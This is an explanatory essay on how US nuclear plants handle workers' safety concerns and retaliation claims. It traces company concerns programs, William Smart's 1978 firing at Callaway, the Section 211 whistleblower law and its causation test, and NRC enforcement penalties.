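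Outside staff can make a program more credible because they don't depend on the plant's managers for promotion. In 1986, Detroit Edison gave SAFETEAM to a company called Syndeco and used investigators from a separate consulting firm. But Syndeco was a Detroit Edison subsidiary, so workers had some reason to doubt its independence. Outsiders also have to learn the plant. When Detroit Edison replaced SAFETEAM, it argued that an ombudsman would better understand the technical complexity of an operating reactor. The Watts Bar interviews suggest that companies should consider independence at each stage, since an outside interviewer does little to reassure workers if their managers write the answers.

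A frightened worker may only be willing to report a concern anonymously, but then an investigator can't ask her questions. Duke Energy's *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program* describes a hotline, run by another company, that addresses this problem. The worker receives a report number and chooses a PIN. After three to five business days, she can log in to read the response or answer questions without giving her name. This would have helped with the letter about the diesel generators, but it doesn't keep a worker anonymous if the facts she reports identify her.

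There is a strong case for opening employee concerns programs to contractors' employees. The NRC's 1994 review noted that these employees have little job security and that their supervisors face cost and schedule pressure. They may also make up a large part of the workforce. In 2006, the TVA Office of the Inspector General tested willingness to report among 335 people randomly selected from the 7,294 with access to TVA's nuclear plants, and 154 of the 335 worked for contractors. A program open only to TVA's own staff would therefore exclude nearly half of the people who might see a problem.

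Most facilities in the 1993 survey asked departing workers about safety concerns. The idea is that people speak more freely once their boss can no longer punish them. This works less well in an industry where many people move from job to job. One TVA worker said in an exit interview that even people who were leaving kept quiet because they feared nobody would rehire them.

Companies also have to decide which subjects the office will take. The NRC's 1994 team worried that some programs accepted only "safety-related" concerns in the narrow technical sense, which could exclude complaints about site security or radiation practices. A broader program picks up more problems, but it can receive many complaints about pay and shifts. A TVA employee worried in 1985 or 1986 that a disgruntled worker could retaliate against a supervisor by filing one weak concern after another, each of which the supervisor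 would have to answer.

Retaliation claims are especially awkward to handle. There is a good argument for accepting them, as the Department of Energy's programs do, because an office that learns of a threatened demotion early may be able to stop it. But here too, the worker can't stay anonymous. At Watts Bar, the contractor's program referred claims of harassment and intimidation to TVA's lawyers. A worker could reasonably doubt that lawyers who defend TVA in court would be impartial. TVA later assigned the report on these claims to its inspector general.

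### Does the office serve workers or the company?

Some people who wrote to the NRC in 1993 thought concerns programs existed only to tell management who was complaining. A more moderate objection is that these programs keep problems away from the regulator. Detroit Edison did want to avoid last-minute allegations at its licensing hearings. Houston Lighting & Power took a similar approach at the South Texas plant, which also had a SAFETEAM. In a letter to the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support organisation, Houston Lighting & Power (1987) doubted that more discussion would be constructive but offered to have SAFETEAM investigate any safety concerns.

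TVA's experience at its unfinished Bellefonte plant in Alabama gives this objection some support. The project manager was alarmed at how many workers were going to the NRC. In about 1983, TVA began stationing a member of its safety review staff at the plant one day a week, as an alternative to the NRC. Within six months the number of concerns had fallen to about one a month, and after a year there were none, so TVA ended the arrangement. Shell's presentation attributes the decline to TVA's effort to teach supervisors why workers went around them. That may be right, but it would be surprising if nobody on a large construction site had any concerns left. Workers might have given up on reporting them. In April 1985 the NRC told TVA that its employees were reluctant to come forward.

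The argument for an internal program is that companies can usually fix problems faster than the NRC can. A concerns office can report the technician's valve problem to the control room the same day. The NRC's 1994 team also believed that most employees would rather settle a matter internally and without publicity. An internal program can still share what it learns with the NRC. Detroit Edison gave the NRC's on-site inspectors the information from its SAFETEAM interviews, with the names removed.

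This seems a good answer as long as workers can still go to the NRC whenever they like, without having to report internally first. In 1993, some commenters to the NRC criticised a company disciplinary code that seemed to require workers to take safety concerns to line management first. The review team thought companies could encourage workers to come to them first, but that punishing someone who wanted to speak only to the NRC, in confidence, raised "substantial legal and policy issues".

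The NRC can also look for signs of diversion. Under the 1997 procedure, inspectors compared two years of concerns from the program with the allegations the NRC had received. If workers in one department went to the NRC but never to the concerns office, the inspectors asked why. They also chose 10 to 20 safety concerns, read the files, and spoke to the workers who were willing to talk. A regional administrator had to approve the review, which took about 60 to 80 hours.

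How much the NRC should rely on company programs has been an open question since SAFETEAM. In 1985, one commissioner hoped the NRC could use such programs' results and avoid duplicating their work. More recently, NRC staff have proposed sending minor technical concerns directly to plants' corrective action programs, without a formal NRC investigation or response. If a worker took such a concern to the NRC because she didn't trust the company, the company could then be the only one looking into it.

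## Why did Congress protect nuclear whistleblowers in 1978?

Nuclear workers had only recently gained a legal remedy for retaliation when companies set up their first concerns programs in the 1980s. Before November 1978, no federal statute specifically addressed firing someone for reporting a safety problem at a nuclear plant.

The law Congress passed in 1978 mainly helps people who want their jobs back. A firing at a Missouri construction site that March matches it much better than two famous earlier cases, neither of which is a close match. Karen Silkwood, who had alleged safety failings at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, died in a car crash in 1974. Three General Electric engineers resigned in 1976 because they had come to think nuclear power was unsafe. Even so, members of Congress may well have had both cases in mind.

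### The ironworker at Callaway

William Smart was an ironworker at the Callaway plant, which Daniel Construction was building for the utility Union Electric. In the autumn of 1977 he noticed defective steel plates in the concrete walls, meant to support other parts of the building. The reinforcing bars in the walls were badly spaced, and the records of who had made particular welds were faulty. He told his supervisors and later the NRC, according to his lawyers' *Brief of William Smart in Support of Exception to Initial Decision* (1978).

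NRC officials met Smart at his home that December. They assured him the agency would protect him from retaliation and asked him to come to the site that night to point out the problems. Daniel demoted him from general foreman to foreman the same month. He later chose to return to being an ordinary ironworker, and on March 21, 1978, Daniel fired him, supposedly for ignoring a foreman's order. Six days later the NRC sent Union Electric a notice of violations, with an inspection report that confirmed many of the problems he had raised.

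Smart's union challenged the firing under its contract with Daniel. According to the arbitrator's opinion, which Smart's lawyers sent to the NRC with *William Smart's Notice of His Reinstatement* (1978), the foreman testified that he had told Smart to straighten a bent rod, and that Smart smirked, shook his head and carried on working. Smart said he never heard the order. The foreman claimed the building had been "dead quiet", but gangs of ironworkers, carpenters and labourers were working there, and the arbitrator noticed that the foreman spoke very softly. The foreman had also been willing to take Smart back on his crew, which would be odd if he thought Smart had openly defied him.

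The general foreman, one level up, decided to fire Smart. He had seen a senior manager's truck repeatedly circle the area where Smart worked, and had been told to keep Smart out of several parts of the site. The personnel director told him to treat Smart like anyone else, and the general foreman testified that nobody "came right out" and told him to fire Smart. But he concluded that Smart's reports to the NRC put Smart in a special position. The arbitrator thought the general foreman had made the decision he believed the company wanted. A more senior manager relied on the general foreman's version of events and approved the firing, apparently with no improper motive.

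After the hearing, Daniel argued that even if the firing was unjustified, Smart should get back pay but not his job, because his "numerous allegations" to the NRC showed disloyalty. The arbitrator said this argument cast further doubt on why the company had fired him. On November 1, the arbitrator ordered Daniel to reinstate Smart with back pay, and Smart returned to work two weeks later.

Smart won because the union contract required Daniel to show good cause for firing him, and Daniel couldn't prove that Smart had disobeyed an order. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether it was illegal to fire someone for talking to the NRC. A worker without a union contract might have had no hearing.

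### Could the NRC do anything?

The NRC tried to investigate the firing, but when its investigators asked on March 30 to see Daniel's records and interview the company's staff, Daniel refused. On April 3, the NRC ordered Union Electric to explain why the NRC should not suspend the plant's construction permits until both companies cooperated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order to Show Cause Why Construction Permits Should Not Be Suspended* (1978). The NRC wanted to know whether Callaway had unsafe conditions that other workers were afraid to report because Smart had been fired.

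An NRC licensing board ruled in September 1978 that the agency could suspend the permits until the companies submitted to the investigation. An appeal board upheld the ruling in February 1979. It found that the NRC had broad authority to investigate, needed no warrant, and did not have to wait for the union's grievance to finish.

The boards never settled whether the NRC could get Smart his job back. The agency's lawyer thought it couldn't order a company to rehire him. "We cannot take care of poor Mr. Smart," he told the licensing board in August 1978. He added that the NRC could adopt a rule or order under which a company that fired such a worker would lose its licence, which would let the agency stop construction of a power plant over a firing.

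Smart's lawyers argued that the NRC's general duty to protect public safety was enough for it to act. If a contractor posted a sign at the gate saying it would dock two days' pay from anyone who reported a safety problem, their brief argued, the NRC would surely step in, and firing Smart had a similar effect. The agency also depended on workers like Smart for information. In September 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for relying almost completely on builders to monitor themselves. It recommended that inspectors seek out information from construction workers.

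Since 1973, federal regulations had forbidden licensees to punish workers for filing certain complaints, but the rule was part of a set of regulations on workers' own radiation safety. NRC staff said those regulations didn't apply in Smart's case. His reports concerned the future safety of the public, and the building did not yet contain any nuclear fuel.

The appeal board dismissed the question of a remedy as moot because Smart was already back at work. His lawyers had objected that he and his coworkers still needed to know what protection they would have the next time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Employment Discrimination Claimed by Mr. W. Smart* (1979) reports that he complained again on November 1, 1979, telling the NRC that a contractor at Callaway was discriminating against him by denying him work. Staff had not yet verified the claim when they wrote the notice.

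### How much did Callaway influence Congress?

The timing suggests a connection. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the NRC's budget on April 10 and 18, 1978, according to the title page of the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizations for fiscal year 1979* (1978). The first hearing was a week after the Callaway order. By mid-May, a Senate committee had published a report on a bill that included protection for nuclear workers.

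The NRC's 1994 review of retaliation gives more direct evidence, attributing the law to the NRC staff's position that they could not give a worker a personal remedy. Smart's case exposed the same gap. But the review's summary of these events doesn't name Smart, and it dates the NRC's claim of its authority to investigate retaliation to 1977, before Daniel fired him. Congress could therefore have learned of the problem some other way. The lawyer's remark about "poor Mr. Smart" can't have prompted the provision, because the Senate committee had reported the provision three months earlier.

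The House and Senate negotiators explained little about their decision. The U.S. Congress' *House Conf. Rep. No. 95-1796* (1978) records that the protection came from the Senate bill, the House bill had nothing similar, and the negotiators accepted the Senate's version. It mentions no individual case. The gap in the NRC's powers was very probably a cause of the law. Smart's case may have brought that gap to the Senate's attention, but the evidence is circumstantial. The evidence for the Silkwood and General Electric cases is even weaker.

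### What the new law did

President Carter signed *Public Law 95-601* on November 6, 1978, five days after the arbitrator ruled for Smart. The law was mainly a budget measure that authorised about $333 million for the NRC. Its tenth section added section 210, "Employee Protection", now called Section 211, to the Energy Reorganization Act.

Section 210 barred employers, including licensees and their contractors, from firing or otherwise discriminating against an employee for any of three kinds of conduct:

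- The employee started or prompted a proceeding under the country's main nuclear laws, or one to enforce their requirements, or was about to.
- The employee testified in such a proceeding, or was about to.
- The employee assisted or took part in such a proceeding, or in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws.

The protection did not extend to a worker who deliberately caused a violation without direction from the employer.

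A worker had 30 days from the firing or other punishment to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, or to have someone else file it. Someone fired on March 21, as Smart was, would have had until April 20. This was a harsh limit for people who had just lost their income and might first have tried to settle with the company. Congress extended it to 180 days in 1992.

The Secretary of Labor had to tell the NRC about each complaint, investigate it within 30 days, and issue a decision within 90, with an opportunity for a public hearing. A worker who won could get much the same remedies as today, including legal costs, which few people who had just lost their jobs could afford. A settlement could end the case only if the worker agreed to it.

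The 90-day limit was optimistic. Smart's lawyers predicted long delays while the department set up the new system and employers challenged it in court. Delays did become a serious problem, and Congress amended the law in 1992 partly to get workers with good cases back to work sooner.

The law did not apply to Smart's own firing because, as his lawyers pointed out, it was not retroactive. This was one reason they kept asking the NRC to rule on its own powers.

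### Why the Labor Department?

Congress gave these claims to the Labor Department partly because NRC staff had said they had no power to restore a worker's job. Congress could also copy several environmental laws that already protected workers who took part in Environmental Protection Agency proceedings and routed their complaints to the Labor Department.

The Senate committee described the nuclear provision as "substantially identical" to those in the Clean Air Act and the Federal Water Pollution Control Act, according to its report, which is quoted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2007). The committee added that those provisions were modelled on a 1947 labour relations law and the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act. Congress had also used almost the same wording in a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, as the U.S. Congress' *Senate Conf. Rep. No.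 94-1302* (1976) shows.

Because of these origins, judges could later look to older cases when the nuclear law was unclear. In 1982 a federal appeals court heard a dispute between the utility Consolidated Edison and a worker who had won his job back. The company said it had fired him for threatening to kill his supervisor. No court had yet decided how section 210 applied when an employer might have had both a legal and an illegal reason to fire someone, so the court used the law's history to justify borrowing precedents from similar situations. In a 1984 case, the Secretary of Labor ruled that decisions under the mine safety laws were a proper guide to section 210.

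Smart's lawyers agreed that the new law would help, but they saw a risk in leaving everything to the Labor Department. They argued that the department might have its own priorities, whereas the NRC knew how badly it needed workers' information. They also thought companies would hesitate to fire a worker if the agency that controlled their licences could order them to take him back. This is a strong argument about deterrence, but a labour agency has more experience of deciding why someone lost a job, and Congress left the NRC free to punish the company.

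### What the wording left unclear

Section 210 covered any employer, "including" NRC licensees, applicants for licences and their contractors. This wording left it unclear whether the section protected contractors' employees at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, which had no NRC licence. The Labor Department eventually decided that it did not. The section also set no standard of proof, so judges had to decide how strong the evidence must be when a company had more than one reason to fire someone.

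The most serious uncertainty was whether the law protected workers who complained only inside the company. Most of the protected conduct concerned a "proceeding", which suggests something before a government agency. The House and Senate negotiators' report supports this narrow reading, since it describes the provision as protection for "taking part or assisting in administrative or legal proceedings of the Commission". On that reading, Smart was protected only once he went to the NRC, not when he first told his supervisors about the steel plates.

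The broader reading relied on the phrase "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear laws. A worker who tells a supervisor about a defective plate is helping to make the plant safe, which is one of those purposes. The narrow reading would also have given careful workers a reason to go to the NRC before speaking to a supervisor, because otherwise their employer could fire them without breaking this law. Companies would then have heard about problems they were in the best position to fix only after the NRC had.

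The Secretary of Labor and most of the appeals courts that considered the question held that the law protected internal complaints, but one court disagreed, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992). Congress did not write that protection into the law until 1992, so for 14 years, whether a worker was protected after telling the company first, as the NRC preferred, could depend on where the plant was.

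## How does a retaliation claim work under federal law?

When Congress rewrote the law in 1992, it settled the dispute over internal complaints, gave workers longer to file, and made retaliation easier to prove. In 2005 Congress extended the law to more employers and let workers take slow cases to federal court.

### Who can bring a claim

The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section, covers companies that hold or have applied for an NRC licence, along with their contractors and subcontractors. It also covers companies licensed by "agreement states", which regulate some nuclear materials in place of the NRC. The law therefore reaches well beyond power plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates these claims, and its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* gives examples that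 include a firm that supplies guards to a plant, a maker of specialised parts, and a pharmacy that dispenses radioactive drugs.

In 1992 Congress extended the law to most Department of Energy contractors, a year after a federal judge dismissed a claim from a former contractor employee at the Hanford site. The law still excludes contractors in the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

The 2005 amendment added the NRC and the Department of Energy to the employers covered by Section 211, but this has had little effect. People can't bring claims against a federal agency unless Congress waives its immunity, and rulings since then have held that Section 211 doesn't do so. An NRC inspector whom the agency punishes for raising a concern therefore has no claim under Section 211. TVA is an exception, because the statute that created it allows people to sue it.

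Federal law may or may not protect job applicants. The Labor Department counts them as employees, and its review board found in one case that a consulting firm had refused to hire a man named Bobreski because of his whistleblowing. But according to The Employment Law Group, a law firm, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee has ruled that an applicant can't sue a prospective employer for retaliating over whistleblowing at a previous job. This is a serious gap for contract workers, who may apply for a new job at each plant.

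### What the law protects

In *Mackowiak* (1984), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law protected internal complaints, and a second appeals court agreed in *Kansas Gas & Electric* (1985). The court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that it did not in *Brown & Root* (1984). The Supreme Court declined to hear the Kansas case in 1986. Congress ended the split in 1992 by protecting an employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation", which it listed as the first protected act. This settled the question only for nuclear workers, and the U.S. Department of Labor noted at the time that it remained open under other whistleblower laws.

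Congress also added protection for testimony to Congress and for workers who refuse to do something illegal, provided they have told the employer why it is illegal. The statute still broadly protects "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear laws. According to OSHA's guide, decisions have protected reports to the news media, at least where they could lead to a federal investigation.

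A worker must genuinely believe that there is a violation or hazard, and a reasonable person with her training must be able to believe it too, but she doesn't have to be right. The law protected a machinist who told coworkers that certain pump parts were defective, even though tests found nothing wrong with the parts. An experienced safety specialist may have to meet a higher standard than a new technician.

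The belief can also stop being reasonable. In one of OSHA's examples, an employee refuses to work in a dusty area without a mask because he fears radioactive contamination. The law protects his refusal at first. If a foreman then tests the air, finds no contamination and explains the result, the employee loses protection unless he has good reason to doubt the test.

The report must also be specific enough for the employer to investigate. According to OSHA, a janitor who will say only that an area "just isn't safe" is probably not protected. The technician from the earlier example, who reported that a particular valve stuck during a particular test, easily meets this standard.

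Employers have argued that employees whose job is to find faults aren't whistleblowers when they report them. Mitsubishi Power Systems sent one of its engineers, William Vinnett, to assess equipment vibrations at the Palisades plant in Michigan. He reported technical errors, breaches of procedure and damage to a pressurised vessel, and had to ask his supervisor repeatedly to discuss them. According to Whistleblower Network News' *ARB protects duty speech, but not investigating duties* (2010), he got a warning letter when they finally met. A month later he asked for another meeting, and the company fired him.

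A Labor Department judge dismissed Vinnett's case because reporting problems was part of his job. The department's review board reversed the dismissal in July 2010, pointing out that the statute protects "any employee", with no exception based on job duties. The board also relied on *Mackowiak*, which held that contractors may not fire quality inspectors "because they do their jobs too well" (quoted in the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, 2010). The judge's rule would have removed protection from the people most likely to find a defect. The board decided only that Vinnett was entitled to try to prove that Mitsubishi had retaliated.

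The adverse action must also be harmful enough that it might discourage a reasonable person from raising concerns. Firing, demotion, discipline and lost overtime can all qualify. Minor slights usually don't, though it can be hard to tell what counts as minor. A TVA employee named Overall won his job back in one case, then brought another because he thought TVA was giving him no meaningful work. He had his old title, schedule and grade, and the board upheld a judge's findings against him, according to the Department of Labor.

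### From complaint to court

Within the 180-day limit, a worker can complain to OSHA orally or in writing, in any language. OSHA first checks whether she has alleged a plausible case: she did something the law protects, her employer knew or suspected it, she suffered an adverse action, and the circumstances suggest a connection between the protected activity and the adverse action. If she has not, OSHA must dismiss the complaint without investigating. Congress added this requirement in 1992 to screen out frivolous claims.

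If the complaint passes the initial screening, OSHA asks the employer for its side and investigates. It can order relief if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. The statute still contains the 30-day and 90-day limits from 1978.

Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. An objection suspends OSHA's order. The judge considers the case afresh, and OSHA doesn't usually take part, so the worker has to prove the case herself. She can demand documents from the company but may have trouble getting them. Vinnett, who had no lawyer, asked to file a motion to make Mitsubishi hand over more records, and the judge refused. The review board told the judge to reconsider.

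The loser can appeal to the Administrative Review Board, which may decline the case, and the Secretary of Labor can choose to review the board's decision. After that, either side has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

Since 1992, a worker who wins before the judge should get her job and back pay during appeals, but not compensation for other harm. A member of Congress cited the case of Carolyn Larry, a Detroit Edison worker. The judge issued his decision in October 1986, but the Secretary of Labor did not order relief until June 1991.

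Under the 2005 amendment, a worker can also start again in a federal district court if the Department of Labor has not reached a final decision within a year of the complaint and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith.

Under the statute, the NRC can't use a pending retaliation case as a reason to delay action on a substantial safety hazard. It also can't treat a Labor Department finding of no retaliation as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist.

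### The two-stage test

Most retaliation cases depend on why the employer acted. Employers rarely admit to retaliation, and they can often point to something the worker did wrong. Section 211 deals with this in two stages.

First, the worker must show that her protected activity was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the adverse action. The activity needn't have been the main reason, or even an important one. In Bobreski's case, the review board asked whether it contributed "at all", according to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. The worker also doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false, since an employer can have both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one.

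If the employee succeeds, the employer can still avoid liability, but only by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This means showing that the claim is highly probable, though the law sets no percentage.

Suppose the technician's company fires her in August, five months after she reported the valve. The company says it fired her because she put a pump back into service in July without a required second check, which she admits. Her lawyer finds an email in which the maintenance manager complains that her valve report "has cost us enough already". Company records show that eight other technicians missed the same check in the past three years. Six received written warnings, and the company fired the other two, who already had warnings for missed checks. She also had an earlier warning, but it was for lateness.

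The technician probably wins at the first stage because the manager helped decide to fire her and his email suggests that he was thinking about her report. The missed check was a real reason for the firing, but that doesn't matter yet.

At the second stage, the company argues that it fires people who miss a check after an earlier warning. Two cases are weak evidence of this, and her warning was for something less serious. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her even if she had never mentioned the valve, the result depends on which test applies.

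| Test | What the worker must show | What the employer must then show | Result at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "because of" test | She would probably have kept her job if she hadn't reported the valve | Nothing | She loses |
| Nuclear law before 1992 | Her report was a motivating factor | It would probably have fired her anyway | She loses |
| Section 211 since 1992 | Her report was a contributing factor | It is highly probable that it would have fired her anyway | She wins |

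The company would probably win under all three tests if it had a written rule that required dismissal and had applied that rule to ten other people who never raised a concern.

The current test sometimes gives a job back to someone who would probably have lost it anyway, and an employer could fairly object to that. Congress accepted this result on purpose. In a 1997 case, *Stone & Webster v. Herman*, a federal appeals court called the test "a tough standard, and not by accident", and cited a House report that harassment of whistleblowers was still too common in parts of the industry. The test also makes practical sense because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Several environmental whistleblower laws are easier on employers, who have to show only that they would probably have made the same decision.

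The review board interpreted "would have done the same anyway" in the case of James Speegle. He was a painter foreman at TVA's Browns Ferry plant who had complained about problems with protective coatings in the plant's cooling systems, according to Whistleblower Network News' *ARB rules for nuclear whistleblower*. In 2004 the contractor Stone & Webster fired him for insubordination after an obscene outburst at a meeting. After the case went back and forth between a judge, the board and an appeals court, the board held that the company must prove it would have fired him, not just that it could have, The Employment Law Group reports. The judge also had to leave out any facts logically connected to his safety complaints, including the anger they had caused. Otherwise, an employer could provoke a worker who complains and then fire him for losing his temper.

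Other rulings favour employers. In a 2020 railway case, an appeals court rejected the "chain of events" theory, under which a report contributes to a firing just because it started the events that led to it. Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects Chain-of-Events Theory of Causation in Whistleblower Cases* (2020) predicts that the same rule will apply to nuclear cases, since both laws use the words "contributing factor". If the technician's report led to a review of recent maintenance that turned up her missed check, she would need more than that sequence of events to win, and the manager's email would help.

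Board members have also disagreed about when to consider the employer's explanation. In Bobreski's case, the majority weighed it at the first stage with the other evidence. One member thought it should be considered only at the second stage, where the employer must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. Under the majority's approach, an employer can win without meeting that standard if it persuades the judge that the report played no part in its decision.

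### Rulings since 2024

Two recent decisions on the test come from Trevor Murray's lawsuit against the bank UBS under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Utility Dive explains that the case matters to nuclear companies because that act and the law protecting nuclear whistleblowers share a framework for proving retaliation.

In February 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Murray had to prove his whistleblowing was a contributing factor, but not that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent", according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. A manager who fires a whistleblower without ill will, to keep the peace on a crew, can therefore still break the law. Morgan Lewis' *Nuclear Whistleblower Cases* (2024) described the ruling as consistent with how the Labor Department already handled Section 211 cases.

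The case then returned to the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, which threw out Murray's verdict in February 2025. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The appeals court thought this let jurors find for Murray without deciding whether his whistleblowing had led to the firing. According to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025), the court held that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause" the decision, and that merely influencing it is not enough.

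Murray's lawyers argued in *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other appeals courts use the broader definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog, so the disagreement among appeals courts remains.

The effect on nuclear workers may be modest. The review board already asked in Bobreski's case whether his whistleblowing "in fact" contributed, and OSHA's guide defines a contributing factor as one that affects the outcome, not one that tends to. But the distinction between helping to cause a decision and merely influencing it is hard to apply, and a company in New York or Connecticut could use it to argue that a manager's irritation about a report was only an influence.

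### Workers who break the rules themselves

The best-known case on the exclusion for deliberate violations involves three control room operators at the Crystal River 3 plant in Florida, who turned out to be at least partly right.

In 1993 Florida Power adopted a new limit, called Curve 8, for hydrogen pressure in a tank that helped maintain the water level in the reactor's cooling system. Operators Fields, Weiss and Stewart thought the limit was unsafe and told the engineering department and a manager. An NRC inspector suggested that they raise it formally with the NRC if they were still worried. On September 2, 1994, the operators received a draft memo from the engineers that defended the curve.

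Two nights later the operators ran their own test with the reactor at full power, according to *Fields v. Department of Labor*, a 1999 brief to the Supreme Court by government lawyers Waxman, Solano and colleagues. They added hydrogen until an alarm light came on, then quickly lowered the water level, which kept the alarm on for 43 minutes. The data were inconclusive, so they repeated the test the next night. This time they warned a coworker to put on protective clothing in case he had to respond to an accident.

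The second test supported their concerns. The NRC acknowledged that they had exposed errors, but also found that they had broken its rule against unauthorised tests. In July 1995 the company learned of the first test, which they had not disclosed. It fired Fields and Weiss and disciplined Stewart.

The operators said they believed the tests were within their authority. The review board accepted that they hadn't known they were breaking the rules, but held that reckless disregard was enough. The operators knew a cooling accident during the test could be catastrophic, and they could have gone to higher managers or the NRC. The appeals court reached the same conclusion in 1999 "regardless of their motives, good or bad". The decision seems right to me on these facts, since the law protects people who report a danger so that they don't have to create one to show that the problem is real.

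The employer has to prove this defence, including that it didn't direct the violation. Exelon succeeded against an inspector, Hibler, who had falsified records of weld inspections. His managers had pressed him to do the inspections, but there was no evidence that they told him to falsify the records. The case of Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at Davis-Besse, was less clear. A jury had convicted him of helping to deceive the NRC, yet in 2012 the board ordered a hearing on whether his employer had directed him, expressly or by implication. According to the Department of Labor, his supervisors had reviewed and edited the plant's answers to the NRC.

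One board member in that case worried that a strict reading of the exclusion would let a company defeat a strong retaliation claim by pointing to a trivial breach of procedure. This is a real risk at nuclear plants because they have so many procedures. The member proposed that a worker's misconduct reduce the award rather than end the case.

### What a worker can win, and what it costs

Besides reinstatement and money, OSHA can order a neutral reference, which may be valuable in an industry where employers know each other. The statute mentions punitive damages only for when an employer disobeys an order and the Labor Department sues to enforce it. Section 211 also leaves state-law claims intact.

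Evidence the employer discovers later can reduce the award, including papers a worker took home to support her case. In 1995 a judge found that Houston Lighting & Power owed relief to two employees, Dean and Lamb, who had raised concerns about security. About a year after Dean lost his job, the company discovered that he apparently had a restricted security document. The judge recommended reinstating Lamb but not Dean, whose back pay would stop on the date the company confirmed what the document was.

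Delay is probably the biggest practical problem. The first judge ruled on Bobreski's claim in January 2009, and the board was still sending the case back for further proceedings in August 2014, according to the Department of Labor's list of decisions. Vander Boegh's claim, on the department's 2006 docket, went through the department and the federal courts and ended in July 2017. These are extreme examples, but ordinary appeals could also be slow, as the review board had a backlog of about two years in 2010. A worker who has found another job by the time the case ends may not want the old one back.

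Legal costs are another obstacle, because the employer pays them only if the worker wins. Murray's legal bills came to $1.77 million, almost twice the $903,300 the jury awarded him. When the appeals court threw out the verdict, he lost the right to collect either amount. A nuclear case before a Labor Department judge may well cost much less, but a technician without a salary could struggle to pay for even a short hearing.

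Many workers have good reason to settle. OSHA or a judge must approve the agreement, which gives workers some protection against unfair terms. But the public may learn very little. For two claims that a worker named Borris brought against different companies, the Department of Labor's list shows only that a judge recommended approving both settlements on July 17, 2007. Coworkers who saw someone lose a job after raising a concern may never find out whether the company paid anything, or why.

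## How does the NRC punish retaliation?

When a worker settles with her employer, her coworkers may never learn what happened. The NRC can bring its own case, which is usually more public. It can act against the manager as well as the company, under a separate rule for each.

The NRC's rule for companies, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids reactor licensees, licence applicants and their contractors from discriminating against employees for protected activity. Its wording closely follows Section 211. The rule for individuals, 10 CFR 50.5, covers anyone who deliberately causes a licensee to break NRC requirements, or who deliberately gives the NRC or a licensee materially false or incomplete information. The NRC's *History of Enforcement Policy* dates this "deliberate misconduct" rule to August 1991.

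A manager who knowingly demotes the technician because of her valve report breaks the second rule by causing the company to break the first. If he believed he was demoting her for poor work, but her report had influenced him, the company could still be liable, though he probably would not be.

Under the NRC's *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (1996), a licensee's share of the blame for a contractor's retaliation depends partly on whether the licensee monitored how the contractor treated people who raised concerns, whether it could have prevented the retaliation, and what it did once it heard the complaint.

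### From allegation to penalty

The NRC's Office of Investigations looks into the retaliation claim. If the evidence points to a serious violation, NRC staff normally offer the company a predecisional enforcement conference. There, the company gives its account of the facts and explains what it has done to correct the problem. The public can usually watch, unless the case is against an individual. The company can also reply in writing or ask for mediation.

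The staff then decide whether a violation occurred and how severe it was. NRC Chairman Wright approved the text for the current enforcement policy in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, and the policy took effect on February 27 (NRC, 2026). It has four severity levels, from I (most serious) to IV. In retaliation cases, the level depends mainly on the rank of the manager responsible and how badly the action hurt the worker. In the policy's examples, the level never depends on how important the worker's safety concern was.

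| Who made the decision, or played a significant part in it | Harm to the worker | Usual level | Level with an aggravating factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive or site vice president | Any | II | I |
| Middle or senior manager | Greater, such as unpaid suspension | II | I |
| Middle or senior manager | Lesser, such as a verbal warning | III | II |
| Supervisor or junior manager | Greater | III | II |
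| Supervisor or junior manager | Lesser | IV | III |

The NRC may treat retaliation as a more severe violation if it made people across the site less willing to raise concerns, if the worker first complained of it inside the company and the company took no meaningful action, or if the company punished someone for contacting the NRC.

The technician's demotion by a middle manager would probably be level II. A verbal warning from her supervisor would be level IV, which normally carries no fine.

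The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), which summarizes a federal notice. Under the enforcement policy, the base amount for power reactors at level I is the maximum rounded down to the nearest $10,000, or $370,000. The base amount is 80% of that ($296,000) at level II and 50% ($185,000) at level III.

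For a level II violation, the staff then ask whether the company found the problem itself and corrected it promptly and fully. A company that did both normally pays nothing, a company that did one pays the base amount, and a company that did neither pays double. In a retaliation case, a full correction must include a remedy for the worker and address the wider climate for raising concerns.

If the technician's employer did neither, doubling the base would give $592,000, but the legal maximum would limit the fine to $372,240. The NRC can fine a company for additional days if the company knew about a violation and had a clear chance to correct it, but didn't.

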